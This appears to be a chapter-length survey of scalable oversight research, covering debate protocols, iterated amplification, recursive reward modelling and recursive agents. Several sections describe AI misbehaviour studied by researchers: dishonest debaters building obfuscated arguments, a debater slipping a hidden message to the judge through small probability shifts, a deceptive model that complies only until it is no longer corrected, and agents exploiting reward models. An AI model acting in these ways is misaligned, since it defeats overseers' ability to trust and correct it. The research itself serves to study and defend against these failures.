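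Irving and colleagues also list ways in which people may fall short of $H$. A judge who already believes Alice's false opening statement may reject the premises Bob needs to refute it. Many judgements also require weighing several kinds of evidence together, while a debate follows a single line of argument. Alice could summarise all the evidence and let Bob attack any part of the summary, but they are confident in this approach only when the evidence combines in a simple way, such as by addition.

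### One false step among a million

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes debates in which people played every role. The debaters argued over physics problems about things like icebergs and a ball on a string. The judges had passed a critical reasoning test but had missed at least one easy physics question, so the problems were hard for them.

Dishonest debaters found several tricks, and Barnes and Christiano changed the rules to stop them. One trick was to use an ambiguous word and decide later what it had meant. To prevent this, they added cross-examination, which lets the opponent question a copy of the debater saved when it made the statement. The copy has no record of the later debate, so it can't adjust its answer to fit. When the debaters were people, a teammate who had read only that far answered instead. Another trick was to keep asking the same question so that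 the debate never ended. After that, debaters had to give up points to choose where the debate went.

Barnes and Christiano could not stop dishonest debaters from using obfuscated arguments. An obfuscated argument has many plausible steps and a few false ones, and the debater who builds it doesn't know which steps are false. Both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong, but the honest one can't find the error and can say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong. A dishonest debater can say the same about a long argument that is entirely correct, so the judge sees nearly the same thing in both cases.

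Their example from logic shows how to make such an argument. Suppose $F$ is false and Alice wants to defend it. She picks a statement $A$ that, as far as anyone can tell, is as likely to be true as false. She then claims that $A$ is true and that $A \Rightarrow F$, meaning that if $A$ is true, so is $F$. One of these claims must be false, but to know which, Bob would have to know whether $A$ is true. Alice defends each claim in the same way, using two more such statements, $B$ and $C$:

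| Step | False only if |
|---|---|
| $B \Rightarrow A$ | $A$ is false and $B$ is true |
| $(B \Rightarrow A) \Rightarrow A$ | $A$ and $B$ are both false |
| $C \Rightarrow (A \Rightarrow F)$ | $A$ and $C$ are both true |
| $(C \Rightarrow (A \Rightarrow F)) \Rightarrow (A \Rightarrow F)$ | $A$ is true and $C$ is false |

Suppose an argument splits a claim into two steps that together imply it, then splits each step the same way. After two rounds, exactly one of the four steps is false, and each is equally likely to be false. After 20 rounds, there are 1,048,576 steps and still only one is false. Every local check passes because each pair of steps implies the claim above it. A judge who examined 1,000 steps at random would have less than a 0.1% chance of finding the false one.

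Sometimes an argument looks suspicious even when the judge can't find its flaw. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number, and a fast test shows that it has prime factors without finding them. A dishonest debater can claim that it has no prime factors below some number $X$ and none above it. The honest debater would have to do much of the work of factoring the number to say which claim is false. Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would fool a judge for long, because the judge could learn that factoring is much harder than running the test. They found no such warning sign in the physics arguments. The honest arguments were also long. In two of them, about 30 nodes made up less than half of the tree, and judges often needed to be at least 99% sure about a leaf to side with the honest debater.

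A commenter suggested that the honest debater could open a debate about whether the argument is obfuscated. The reply was that an expert's reasons may be hard to defend in a debate. Someone who has solved many physics problems may feel that one approach will get messy and another won't, without being able to show a judge why. Barnes and Christiano give examples showing that capable people can make obfuscated arguments, but they don't report how often such arguments succeed, and they had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws.

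Amplification can run into the same problem, even though it has no opponent with a reason to obfuscate. A person splitting an unfamiliar question may choose subquestions that the model can't answer reliably. The resulting tree may look the same as a good one unless somebody unpacks all of it, which is feasible for the inquiry, with its 100 leaves. Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can trust an argument only if a random search would find a flaw in it, either because the argument is small or because it stays correct unless many steps are false. They believed that many important decisions can't be justified by arguments of either kind.

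### Every step on paper

One solution is to write out the whole argument instead of using a tree. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), Alice writes every step. Bob reads them all and names one he thinks is wrong, and a person judges that step given the earlier ones it uses. An obfuscated argument no longer works, because the false step is written out and Bob has time to check every step.

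The protocol has been proved complete and sound. Complete means that an honest Alice with a true claim probably wins, whatever Bob does. Sound means that an honest Bob probably wins when the claim is false, whatever Alice does. (Soundness here describes the whole game rather than a single local check.) For an argument of $T$ steps, the honest side needs time proportional to about $T \log T$, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The method is called doubly efficient because the number of human judgements is also limited and doesn't grow with $T$.

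Many steps in an argument have no certain answer. In one example, Alice reviews studies of whether caffeine helps students learn and leaves one out because its method is flawed. She gives a 3/4 probability that a person would agree with leaving it out. If Bob objects, raters look at the study, and Alice wins if the share who agree is close enough to 3/4.

Alice could also exploit an argument that simulates random events by choosing outcomes that are each plausible but together extremely unlikely, a problem Irving and colleagues noticed in 2018. To prevent this, each debater asks an isolated copy of the other for a random number between 0 and 1. They add the two numbers and drop any whole part. The result is random as long as either number is, so neither debater can choose the outcome.

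The number of judgements depends on a constant $K$. If every human judgement shifts in probability by at most $\varepsilon$, the probability of the final answer shifts by at most $K\varepsilon$. To settle one disputed step, the published protocol takes

$$192\,(150K)^2 \log 100$$

samples of human judgement, which is about 20 million when $K$ is 1. A proof has no need for small constants, and a working system might need far fewer, but "constant" doesn't mean cheap.

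A more basic limitation is that Alice must be able to write out the argument. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that a version people can check may be far too long for a model to produce, even if the model's own reasoning is short. For a large change to a computer program, Alice would have to document every piece of code fully enough to answer any plausible criticism in advance.

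### Ten subclaims at 90 percent

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, go back to the tree but no longer ask Bob to find the error. Alice is now the prover and Bob the estimator. Alice states an answer, and Bob states how likely the original claim is to be true. Each round then goes as follows:

1. Alice says whether Bob's last probability was too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims.
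2. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on each other.
3. The rules work out what those probabilities imply for the claim above. Alice gains if Bob's old probability was wrong in the direction she named, and loses if it was wrong in the other direction.
4. Alice picks the subclaim on which she thinks Bob is most mistaken, and the next round is about that one.

In the last round, a person's judgement takes the place of Bob's new probabilities.

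Suppose Alice splits a false claim into ten subclaims, one of them false, and neither model knows which. Bob says the claim has a 0% chance of being true. He then says that exactly one subclaim is false and that each is equally likely to be false, so each has a 90% chance of being true. This is consistent with his first answer. (If he had treated the subclaims as independent, the chance that all ten are true would be 35%, and Alice could have gained by saying that his first answer was too low.) The subclaim she picks is probably true, so Bob is off by only 10 percentage points. If she obfuscates again, he is off by about 1 percentage point. To gain much, she would have to know where the false step is.

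Bob can use the same strategy against an honest argument. If Alice's ten subclaims are all true, he can still say that exactly one is false, and his error on each is again only a tenth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require an honest argument to be stable. A split of a claim into subclaims is $\rho$-stable if, whenever the answer to each subclaim is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$, the answer to the claim is wrong with probability at most $\rho\varepsilon$, however the errors are correlated. If a claim needs all ten subclaims to be true, $\rho$ is 10. If two-thirds of studies find that a drug works and the claim is that a majority do, $\rho$ is about 4, because a quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority.

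For a tree with $d$ levels of splitting, an honest Alice with a stable argument expects a payoff of at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$. For any strategy of Alice's, stable or not, there is a Bob who limits her average payoff to

$$\frac{P(\text{Alice's answer is right})}{\rho^{d+1}} + \eta,$$

where $\eta$ can be as small as Bob's computing power allows. She does best by giving right answers that she can support with stable arguments. If her only argument for a true answer is unstable, the protocol rejects it. That makes the protocol less useful but doesn't let a false answer through.

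The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the main theorem. An earlier preprint defined stability using conditional probabilities (the probability of one subclaim given the answers to others), while the corrected definition uses the probability of each subclaim alone. The difference matters when ten subclaims are all true but Bob says that exactly one is false. His probability for each subclaim alone is off by only 0.1, but once nine have turned out to be true, he gives the last one a probability of zero. Chen, Li and Xun, who are now among the paper's authors, found and fixed the error.

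The corrected theorem still doesn't show how to get such a Bob. The proof starts with an estimator that assigns equal probability to every combination of answers, and adjusts it whenever Alice can distinguish its probabilities from the truth. Each adjustment requires knowing the truth, which takes exponential computing power, so nobody could run the procedure. The proof shows only that a fairly small estimator exists. The bound on its size includes a factor of $2^{3q}$ for $q$ subclaims per split, which is about a billion when $q = 10$. The guarantee also covers average performance over many questions, and Bob's best strategy depends on Alice's.

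### Spot checks on 99 papers

Four of the same researchers removed the last two restrictions with a new protocol in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026). Alice states which subclaims are true. If Bob then shows that her conclusion is too sensitive to a few errors, she loses at once. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, and the debate continues there.

How he picks is the clever part. Let $B$ stand for any set of subclaims whose answers, if reversed, would overturn the conclusion. Bob gives each subclaim a weight $t_i \ge 0$ so that every such set has a total weight of at least 1, and he makes the total over all subclaims as small as possible:

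$$\rho = \min \sum_i t_i \quad \text{such that} \quad \sum_{i \in B} t_i \ge 1 \text{ for every } B.$$

He then picks subclaim $i$ with probability $t_i/\rho$. If Alice's conclusion is false, her wrong answers form one of these sets, so he picks a wrong answer with probability at least $1/\rho$. He doesn't need to know which answers are wrong. Over $d$ levels, he catches her with probability at least $\rho^{-d}$.

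Suppose Alice claims that most of 99 papers support an assumption, and lists 66 that do. If the majority claim is false, at least 17 of the 66 must be wrong, so checking one at random catches her about a quarter of the time. With three levels of such claims, the full tree has 970,299 leaves, but a single debate catches a false argument at least one time in 64, and 293 debates catch it with 99% probability. If Alice can list only 50 supporting papers, a single error overturns the majority. Then $\rho$ is 50, and Bob can object that her argument is too delicate.

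In the inquiry, this makes a false yes much easier to catch than a false no. If Alice says that exactly one part of the report contains evidence, the conclusion depends on that part alone, so $\rho$ is 1 and Bob goes straight to it. If she falsely says that none of the ten parts contains evidence, $\rho$ is 10. Over two levels, Bob then catches her in one debate out of 100. He would need 459 debates to be 99% sure of catching her, but he could have read all 100 leaves instead.

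Honesty is now each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, and this guarantee holds for each question separately. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it can only query human judgement. To be right with probability $1-\varepsilon$, an overseer needs at least $(1-2\varepsilon)\rho^d$ judgements. When a conclusion needs every subclaim to be true, this minimum is nearly the number of leaves. The proof largely confirms what Barnes and Christiano suspected in 2020. Debate can handle an obfuscated argument if its conclusion would survive some errors, but a long chain in which every step matters is as hard to check as before. Mathematical subclaims often rest on such chains, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest requiring machine-checked proofs for them and debating the rest.

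### True statements with another purpose

All these guarantees cover only the verdict. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) studies what else a debate can communicate. A model can usually win honestly in many ways, and it can choose among them to serve another goal. For example, Alice could correctly establish when the treasurer knew while quoting only pages that also make the clerk look guilty.

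Holland and colleagues measured this effect in a formal model of doubly-efficient debate with uncertain judgements. The judge rejects a stated probability only if it is off by at least $1/(4d)$, where $d$ is now $150K$ rounded up, so the threshold is 1/600 when $K$ is 1. Alice can therefore send a message unrelated to the debate by shifting each probability slightly up or down, without reducing her chance of winning much. Each shift reveals very little, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. The paper's partial remedy is for Bob to look for errors that persist over several recent rounds. This makes the strategy harder but does not guarantee that the debate carries no hidden message.

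The result is consistent with the earlier theorems, which don't cover side effects. But it matters to an overseer who reads the debate and then makes other decisions. For example, the charity's board might get the right answer about the treasurer and still dismiss an innocent clerk.

### Training small models to play

*When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026), an AAAI symposium paper, describes the first attempt to train language models on prover-estimator debate. Guan and Hou used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages that are often several thousand words long. Both players began as copies of a one-billion-parameter Llama model, and GPT-5-mini and Gemini Flash 2.0 replaced the human judge.

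Training ran for up to 100 rounds, with three debates per question. The researchers updated the estimator every round to bring its probabilities closer to the judge's answers, and the prover every fifth round to increase its reward. Neither learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover's average reward was mostly negative. The prover's measured distance from its starting point hardly changed. Versions with three and eight billion parameters did no better, though the largest took four days to train for 120 rounds. In a sample debate, the prover's subclaims had little to do with the claim above them, and the estimator gave nearly every claim a probability close to 50%.

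Guan and Hou say in their summary that the players settled into degenerate strategies, either exploiting the estimator's weaknesses or giving no information. Their results mostly show a failure to learn, since a prover that barely changed can't have learned to exploit the estimator. They argue that scale isn't the only problem, because incentives that work in theory may not produce a usable training signal. That worry is reasonable, especially when the proof gives no usable way to find the estimator. But they also list small models and limited computing power as limitations, and an experiment whose estimator can't follow a long passage doesn't fairly test either explanation.

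The experiment also differed from the theory. Guan and Hou trained the estimator on the judge's answers to individual subclaims, whereas the protocol uses a human judgement only at the end. They used a majority vote at the leaves to represent stability, but voting makes leaf answers more reliable without making a conclusion less sensitive to errors. The trees were shallow, and they did not measure obfuscation. They report neither final accuracy nor results for the two simpler systems they had planned as comparisons. The theorem therefore remains untested, and the experiment mainly shows that getting models to play at all is harder than one would expect from the theory.

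Simpler forms of debate have done better. In Irving and colleagues' own test, two agents revealed pixels of a handwritten digit to a classifier that could see only six pixels, and the classifier's accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9%. Li and colleagues consider later studies some evidence that debate helps certain limited language-model judges.

### A debate over a kitten

Demski doubts that debate needs these trees. *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* starts from Stuart Armstrong's hypothesis that if an outcome would badly violate people's values, somebody could explain to them why. Demski extends this to say that every bad argument has a defeater (an explanation of what is wrong with it), and that every bad defeater has one too. Debate could then protect people from bad advice even if no tree of small, checkable steps supports the right answer.

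In his game, the judge reacts to each statement as it is made. A player who gives a convincing defeater gains one point, and the other player loses two. For example, someone who has found $100 asks what to do with it, and the first model suggests buying a kitten. The second objects that the person may have to move to a flat that doesn't allow pets, and suggests buying doughnuts for colleagues instead. The judge agrees, but the first model replies that a friend would take the kitten and that the colleagues are health-conscious. The judge agrees again, and the second model concedes.

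The larger penalty is there to discourage lying to get the last word. Suppose a false defeater convinces the judge, the debate ends straight afterwards with probability $p$, and otherwise the opponent exposes the lie. With a penalty of one point, the liar expects $1 - (1-p) = p$, so lying always pays. With a penalty of two, the liar expects

$$1 - 2(1-p) = 2p - 1,$$

which is negative if the debate is more likely to continue than to stop.

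Demski accepts that his argument covers less than Irving and colleagues' theorem. It can justify debate for problems like those in NP, where a person can understand the whole explanation once a model has found it. In reply to his earlier question about judging, Vanessa Kosoy thought this would still be useful, because an AI might find such explanations much faster than all of humanity could.

Shah disagreed, arguing that the scoring can discourage Bob from exposing Alice's lies. Bob gains a point for exposing a lie, but then loses two if Alice makes up a convincing reply. If the chance of such a reply is above one half, he does better to stay silent. Shah also argued that if every argument, honest or not, has some convincing counterargument, no scoring rule can make honesty the only stable outcome, because nothing in the game distinguishes it from dishonesty. Demski conceded that his scoring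 helps only under odd assumptions, and that debate looks doomed under those assumptions anyway.

Shah had claimed that Demski's assumptions imply weak factored cognition, because one can turn the defeaters into a tree of questions. Demski responded by asking what Plato had eaten two days before he met Socrates. If Plato ate fish, then "fish" is the correct answer, but no argument available to anyone could establish it, so there is no tree. Shah had been counting an answer as correct only if arguments could justify it, and he also conceded that his claim didn't hold for correct answers in general.

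By the end, both thought the case for debate depends on models finding lies harder to come up with than refutations during training. Demski hoped that a model used to arguing honestly would stay honest, because its first attempts at lying would be clumsy and lose. He admitted that it would be hard to become confident of this, and said that spelling out the argument had left him with less faith in debate.

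## Training a model on the tree's answers

Iterated amplification trains a model to directly give the answers that a person reaches with its help, so it needs no opponent, unlike debate, which trains a model through wins and losses. If amplification works, the charity's board can put its question to one model instead of paying for 111 copies each time.

### One level at a time

Write $M$ for the model and $\text{Amp}(M)$ for a person who may put subquestions to $M$. In the version that Christiano and colleagues built in 2018, training has four steps:

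1. Draw a question $Q$. The person asks a subquestion, reads $M$'s answer, asks another, and after a fixed number of subquestions writes an answer $A$. Save the whole exchange.
2. Train a second model, $H'$, to predict what the person writes at each point in these exchanges.
3. Draw many more questions and answer them in the same way, with $H'$ in the person's place.
4. Train $M$ to produce $A$ when it sees only $Q$.

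All four steps run at the same time, so the subanswers improve as training goes on. The second model is meant to save labour. It only has to learn how the person splits questions and combines answers, which should take far fewer examples than learning to answer the questions.

At first $M$ answers at random and is no help. In the inquiry, the person can still answer a question about two pages alone, and $M$ learns to copy those answers. The person can then answer a question about twenty pages by asking $M$ about ten pieces, and $M$ learns to answer about twenty pages directly. After that, the person can manage all 200. Nobody ever runs the full tree, because each training example needs only one parent and its ten subanswers. ($M$ has to take in the whole report, as it did in the 2018 design, while the person looks up only small parts of it.)

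If training worked perfectly, $M$ would end up agreeing with the person it helps:

$$M(Q) = \text{Amp}(M)(Q) \quad \text{for every } Q.$$

This condition defines HCH, with $M$ as the machine that Hugh consults. Repeatedly replacing the $M$ on the right with $\text{Amp}(M)$ adds one level of people to the tree each time. Hubinger (2020) notes in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* that reaching the limit of this process requires a perfect predictor, which would take unlimited data, an infinitely large model and unlimited training time.

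In practice, $M$ copies the amplified system imperfectly in every round and then supplies the subanswers for the next, so its mistakes can add up from level to level, as they do in a tree of unreliable copies. The 2018 experiments showed a small loss of accuracy. $M$ was always less accurate than the amplified system it was copying, and at each depth that system was slightly less accurate than $M$ was one level down.

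$M$ may also be asked subquestions unlike any it has trained on. The designer's pool of training questions has to include both the questions anyone cares about and the subquestions people will ask. If the pool contains nothing like "Who is R.K.?", $M$ may answer it with nonsense, and the conclusion the person draws from that nonsense becomes training data.

The procedure resembles the training of AlphaZero, a program that plays Go and chess. AlphaZero uses a neural network to search through possible moves, then trains the network to predict what the search found. But AlphaZero also learns from who won the game. In amplification, only the way the person splits questions and combines the answers defines a good answer, so no outside score corrects the system if it drifts. According to *AGISF Week 4*, a summary of a 2023 course session on scalable oversight, both amplification and distillation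 must preserve the system's alignment with human values. If one round loses a little of that alignment, the next round starts with less.

### Five toy problems

The 2018 experiments used a hand-written program in place of the person. In one problem, the model sees a rule for shuffling 64 items and has to say where an item ends up after, say, 30 shuffles. If $\sigma(x)$ is where one shuffle sends item $x$, the program uses

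$$\sigma^{30}(x) = \sigma^{15}(\sigma^{15}(x)).$$

The program asks $M$ where the item is after 15 shuffles, then where 15 more would take it from there. The program can look up the result of a single shuffle. The other problems included finding the value of a variable defined through a chain of other variables and the distance between two points in a network.

The program for distances breaks the rule that subquestions should be smaller than the question. To find the first step on the shortest route from $x$ to $y$, it asks $M$ that same question. It then takes a second candidate, either another answer from $M$ or a random neighbour of $x$, and keeps whichever seems closer to $y$. Wrong answers did not persist despite this circularity, presumably because the program could look up which points are neighbours and so kept bringing in facts about the network.

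For comparison, Christiano and colleagues also trained models directly on the correct answers. Amplification solved all five problems with at worst a modest slowdown, and used about twice as much computation per question. Direct training needed tens of millions of correct answers, while amplification called on the program from 6,000 times for the variables problem to 24,000 times for the distances problem. $M$ still trained on a huge number of examples, but $H'$ and $M$ generated them together.

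If a person needed ten minutes for each split, 24,000 splits would take about two working years, and ten million answers at the same pace would take more than 800 working years. But Christiano and colleagues point out that realistic questions would probably need many more splits than these did, because a model of a person is harder to learn than a model of a short program.

The problems also left the hardest parts untested. Each had a correct answer that a computer could work out, which the researchers needed to measure accuracy, and a good way to split each one was already known. Nobody had to judge whether a messy set of subanswers supported a conclusion, and no subanswer was open to dispute. The experiments show that training can be stable when $M$ learns from its own improving answers.

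### Copying an answer or earning approval

In the 2018 version, $M$ learned to imitate the amplified system's answers. A developer could instead let $M$ write its own answer, have the person score it with $M$'s help, and train $M$ to score higher. Hubinger calls this approval-based amplification.

Imitation trains $M$ to write what the root of the inquiry would have written, while approval lets it find something no copy would have thought of, for example that the invoice numbers in the memo of 3 March were not issued until June. If people are better at recognising good ideas than at having them, approval should produce the more capable model. But $M$ can also exploit this gap, since an idea that sounds right and is wrong receives just as much approval. If the idea's flaws take years to show, as with a transit plan, the approval-trained model will look better than it is until then.

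The two methods also have different ideal limits. Imitation leads to HCH, which consists entirely of people. Approval leads to a tree where people alternate with models, each trained to win the approval of a person who relies on an earlier model. To trust that tree, one must know what each model does to get a good score. Hubinger notes that approval also leads to HCH if people score an answer by how close it comes to what they would have said before seeing it. Scoring answers this way loses the new ideas that made approval attractive.

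A model trained by imitation might give simpler and less useful answers if it chooses them for their effects, because such answers make the person who reads them easier to predict.

### Assistants for the person who scores

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposed *recursive reward modelling*, in which people split up the scoring itself. A reward model learns from a person's ratings to predict how that person would rate new work, and then scores the many attempts that nobody has time to read. Developers first train an agent $A_1$ this way on a task people can judge unaided. $A_1$ then helps people rate the work of $A_2$, which helps them rate the work of $A_3$, and so on.

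The main example is an agent that writes fantasy novels. Reading a whole novel for every rating would be far too slow, so helpers summarise the plot, check the grammar, follow how the characters develop and assess the prose. Each of these jobs is easier than writing a novel, and people can train a helper for each. Hubinger treats the scheme as a form of amplification that uses reward modelling instead of imitation.

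This method relies on work being easier to judge than to produce. Leike and colleagues concede that this fails for yes-or-no questions, where judging the answer takes the same work as answering. They expect judging to be easier again if the agent also has to explain its answer. For the treasurer, that means scoring the memo and the dates along with the "yes".

The list of things to check has to be complete. If helpers check a novel's plot, grammar and prose but nobody checks whether it copies an existing book, training may well favour plagiarism. As one remedy, Leike and colleagues suggest having one agent propose how to divide the scoring and another look for omissions. This helps only if the second agent doesn't have the same blind spots as the first.

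They also left open whether a helper's small errors lead to larger ones in the agent it helps to train. Reward models have errors that agents can exploit. In an Atari experiment that they reproduce, researchers froze a trained reward model and trained a new agent against it. The agent's predicted score rose while its actual game score collapsed. They recommend collecting new ratings throughout training, so that people can correct the reward model when an agent starts to exploit it. With several levels of helpers, somebody has to collect new ratings at every level.

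### Right answers for other reasons

Even if every training answer is correct and $M$ matches them all, $M$ may have a goal other than giving the tree's answers. It might give those answers only for as long as different ones would get it corrected. In training, such a model produces the same text as one that does aim to give the tree's answers, so no number of matching answers can tell the two apart. Hubinger calls this the problem of inner alignment and thinks much of the earlier writing on amplification and debate neglected it.

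He proposes that $\text{Amp}(M)$ oversee $M$. The person, with the model's help, would use tools for reading $M$'s internal workings and search for inputs that make it misbehave. This could happen each time training moves on to a newer version of the amplified system, but $M$ may become deceptive between two inspections and learn to hide it before the next. Alternatively, developers could train $M$ both to match the tree's answers and to lower the overseer's estimate of the risk of catastrophe. That could steer $M$ away from deception from the start, but it could also teach $M$ to look harmless to this particular overseer.

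Deception may be too hard to spot directly, so Hubinger suggests checking for a simpler property that rules it out. The overseer could check that $M$ chooses each answer by a fixed standard, such as closeness to what HCH would say, and never by the effects the answer will have.

The overseer is always at least as capable as the systems $M$ learned to copy. But $M$ may have learned a more compact way to do the same work and become more capable than those systems. Hiding something may also be easier than finding it. This research proposal included no experiments, and everything in it depends on how well people can read a model's internals.

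### Summaries of summaries

*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) was the first large test of these ideas on a task that no program could score. The researchers, who included Leike and Christiano, trained versions of GPT-3 to summarise novels. GPT-3 could read only 2,048 tokens at once, so a program cut each book into pieces of about 600 tokens. The model summarised each piece, then summarised 10 to 13 of those summaries together, and continued until one summary covered the whole book. The tree for a typical book had about 200 leaves and three levels above them. A single model wrote all the summaries, and at each node it also saw the summaries of earlier passages from the same level.

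People first wrote summaries for the model to imitate, then chose the better of two summaries it had written. A reward model learned from those choices. Comparing two summaries of a leaf took about 1.8 minutes, while reading the passage and writing a summary took about 6.5. Neither task required reading the whole book. Reading it would have taken over 12 hours, and writing a summary another hour.

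For the final test, the researchers chose the 40 most popular books of 2020, which GPT-3 had not seen, and had two people read each one and rate the summaries from 1 to 7. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries received a 6, and just over 15% received a 5. Summaries written by people sometimes got these scores too, but on average they were much better than the model's. The model's summaries often read like lists of events, and one for Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* left out his presidency.

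During training, raters judged each summary only against the text the model had received at that node, which above the leaves meant other summaries. In one leaf passage, from *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the heroine's hand. He wants to dance, but the passage alone doesn't make that clear, and the model wrote that he asked for her hand in marriage. A summary one level up that repeated this mistake would be faithful to its input and deserve a good rating. Consistent with this, whole-book summaries scored well below the summaries at any single step.

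Wu and colleagues would have liked raters to consult the original text when the summaries looked wrong, but the model's short context window made that impractical. Reward also did not pass between nodes, so the leaf that invented the proposal was not penalized for the confusion it caused in higher-level summaries. Some things cannot be captured in any single leaf's summary, such as a growing resentment that shows in one small detail per chapter, because each detail is too minor to mention.

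Training higher up the tree gave disappointing results. A model trained on only the first ten or so leaves and the node above them did as well on whole books as one trained on every level, and the last model trained on the full tree was noticeably worse than the one before it. The researchers could not say why, but they did find that raters agreed with each other less when working from less coherent summaries. This suggests that human feedback may become less reliable towards the top of the tree, where errors have accumulated.

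A program always split the book into parts. The project left out the step of iterated amplification that would have trained a model to go from book to summary directly, because a whole book was too long for GPT-3's input. GPT-5 accepts up to 272,000 tokens, enough for most novels.

### Agents that learn to delegate

Recursive language models choose how to split a problem, and they often choose badly. Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 on a set of long problems made of interdependent parts. It solved 38.7% alone, 50.6% when it could write code and call copies of itself, and 65.6% when it also received hints on how to divide the work. On the mathematics problems, calling copies reduced its score from 26.0% to 5.6% without hints and raised it to 32.0% with them.

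Small models can do worse when they can delegate than when they work alone. In *HERMES*, Li, Goswami and colleagues (2026) gave a four-billion-parameter model competition mathematics problems. It solved 37.1% alone and 16.2% when it could hand work to fresh copies of itself, even though the copies gave it up to seven times as much room to think. Much larger models did as well or better with the copies. Delegation is evidently a separate skill from mathematics, and the small model hadn't learned it.

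Researchers have started to train models to decompose questions. Zhang and colleagues trained a model with eight billion parameters to imitate 1,000 filtered runs of a model with 480 billion. The smaller model's scores on four unrelated tests rose by a median of 28%. Li and colleagues first trained a small model to imitate successful runs by stronger models, then gave it a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. This closed the gap between the small model and the stronger ones. Both groups trained only the root, the model at the top of the tree, so they did not score the copies below it separately.

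In *Recursive Agent Optimization* (Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026), published in May, every node earns a reward. If $s(X)$ between 0 and 1 measures success at task $X$, and $C(X)$ is the set of subtasks the node handed out, the reward is

$$R(X) = s(X) + \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{|C(X)|}\sum_{c \in C(X)} s(c).$$

The second term is a bonus for handing out subtasks that the copies complete. With $\lambda = 0.4$, if a node succeeds and eight of its ten copies succeed, it earns $1 + 0.4 \times 0.8 = 1.32$. If the node fails but eight copies still succeed, it earns 0.32. The success score can come from a program that checks the result or from another language model acting as judge. When neither is available, a node can receive the root's score.

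Gandhi and colleagues trained models on three kinds of task: crafting an item in a simulated game, answering questions about very long game transcripts, and researching questions on the web. They compared each with a model trained to work alone:

| Task | Working alone | With copies |
|---|---|---|
| Crafting, 8,000 tokens of context | 24% | 95% |
| Crafting, ample context | 73% | 96% |
| Hardest crafting tasks only, ample context | 20% | 88% |
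| Long transcripts (average score out of 1) | 0.203 | 0.320 |
| Web research | 24% | 40% |

The crafting models had trained only on medium-difficulty tasks, so the result on the hardest tasks suggests that they had learned a method that generalizes. Copies also saved time on those tasks by working in parallel. In web research, however, each subquestion usually depended on the previous answer, and the recursive system took 18 times as long as the single agent on questions both could answer.

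When the researchers rewarded the number of successful copies instead of the share that succeeded, the model launched more and more copies on easy and unnecessary subtasks, and its success rate fell sharply after 40 training steps. Rewarding the share prevented this. But a node that delegates a single trivial subtask still gets the full bonus, so the bonus is a poor measure of whether the subtasks were useful.

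### Criteria written in advance

Lyu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents*, address this weakness. In their October system, SERA, a parent writes a rubric for every subtask before the copy starts work. The rubric lists criteria with weights $w_j$ that add up to 1. Once the copy has finished, the same model scores its work on each criterion, giving scores $c_j$ between 0 and 1, and the copy earns

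$$s = g\sum_j w_j c_j,$$

where $g$ is 0 if it did not complete the subtask and 1 if it did. The parent can't change the rubric after seeing the result. Only the root's reward comes from the actual outcome.

A model that writes its own marking scheme could make it easy. Lyu and colleagues therefore train the rubrics separately. They run the same subtask several times from the same starting point, and a program or an outside model labels each attempt a success or a failure. For every success $i$ and failure $j$, the rubric incurs a loss of

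$$\max(0,\ \delta - s_i + s_j),$$

which is zero only if it scores the success higher by at least the margin $\delta$. They avoided training the rubrics on the root's reward, because the same model writes rubrics and does the work, and the two could drift together towards high scores for poor work.

SERA also gives each delegation a reward equal to the share of the tree's leaves below it, provided the root succeeds. In the inquiry, each of the root's ten subquestions covers ten of the 100 leaves, so each would earn 0.1. If the root instead passed the whole question unchanged to one copy, which then split it into ten, that first delegation would earn 1. The measure therefore discourages trivial subtasks, but on its own it also rewards passing the problem on without dividing it.

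On the crafting game, SERA succeeded in 74.3% of tasks, compared with 68.9% for Recursive Agent Optimization. On a second game, in which agents have to coordinate, it scored 65.1%, compared with 51.9%. Most of the improvement depended on training the rubrics. With untrained rubrics and no reward for delegation, the score on the second game was 51.1%, and training the rubrics raised it to 60.3%. On the crafting game, the trained rubrics did slightly better than rubrics that Kimi, a much larger model, wrote and applied. Lyu and colleagues tested one small model on two synthetic games, and they list both as limitations.

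A rubric can still include only the criteria the parent thought of, so if nobody asked a copy about forgery, its answer can leave out page 190 and still meet every criterion.

### Success or a sound step

These systems all train the nodes of a tree, but what earns a node its reward varies a good deal:

| System | What the training rewards | Where the score comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | Matching the amplified answer | A program standing in for a person, and the model's own subanswers |
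| Wu and colleagues | A good summary of the node's input | People, through a reward model |
| Li and colleagues | A correct final answer (root only) | Known answers |
| Gandhi and colleagues | Success at the node's task and its subtasks | A program or a language model |
| Lyu and colleagues | The root's success; a rubric score below it | A program for the root, the model itself elsewhere |

Only the book project trained its model mainly on people's judgements of individual steps. The recent agents learn mostly from whether they succeed, and the two signals catch different mistakes. Suppose the ten subanswers about the treasurer don't include the date of the audit, and the root guesses yes. A person checking that step would reject it, but the guess would still earn the full reward for success if it was right. Now suppose a leaf invents a memo, and the root reasons correctly from it to a false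 answer. A person checking the root's step would approve it. Training on success would penalise the error, but only if somebody already knew that the treasurer was innocent.

That last condition is easy to meet in a crafting game, where a program can check whether the item exists. An overseer usually wants a tree because no program can check the answer. Training on success also favours any split that leads to right answers, even if a person couldn't follow it. If a developer trains an agent this way on checkable tasks and then asks it about a transit plan, the developer is hoping that what it learned carries over, and has no record of people approving its steps.

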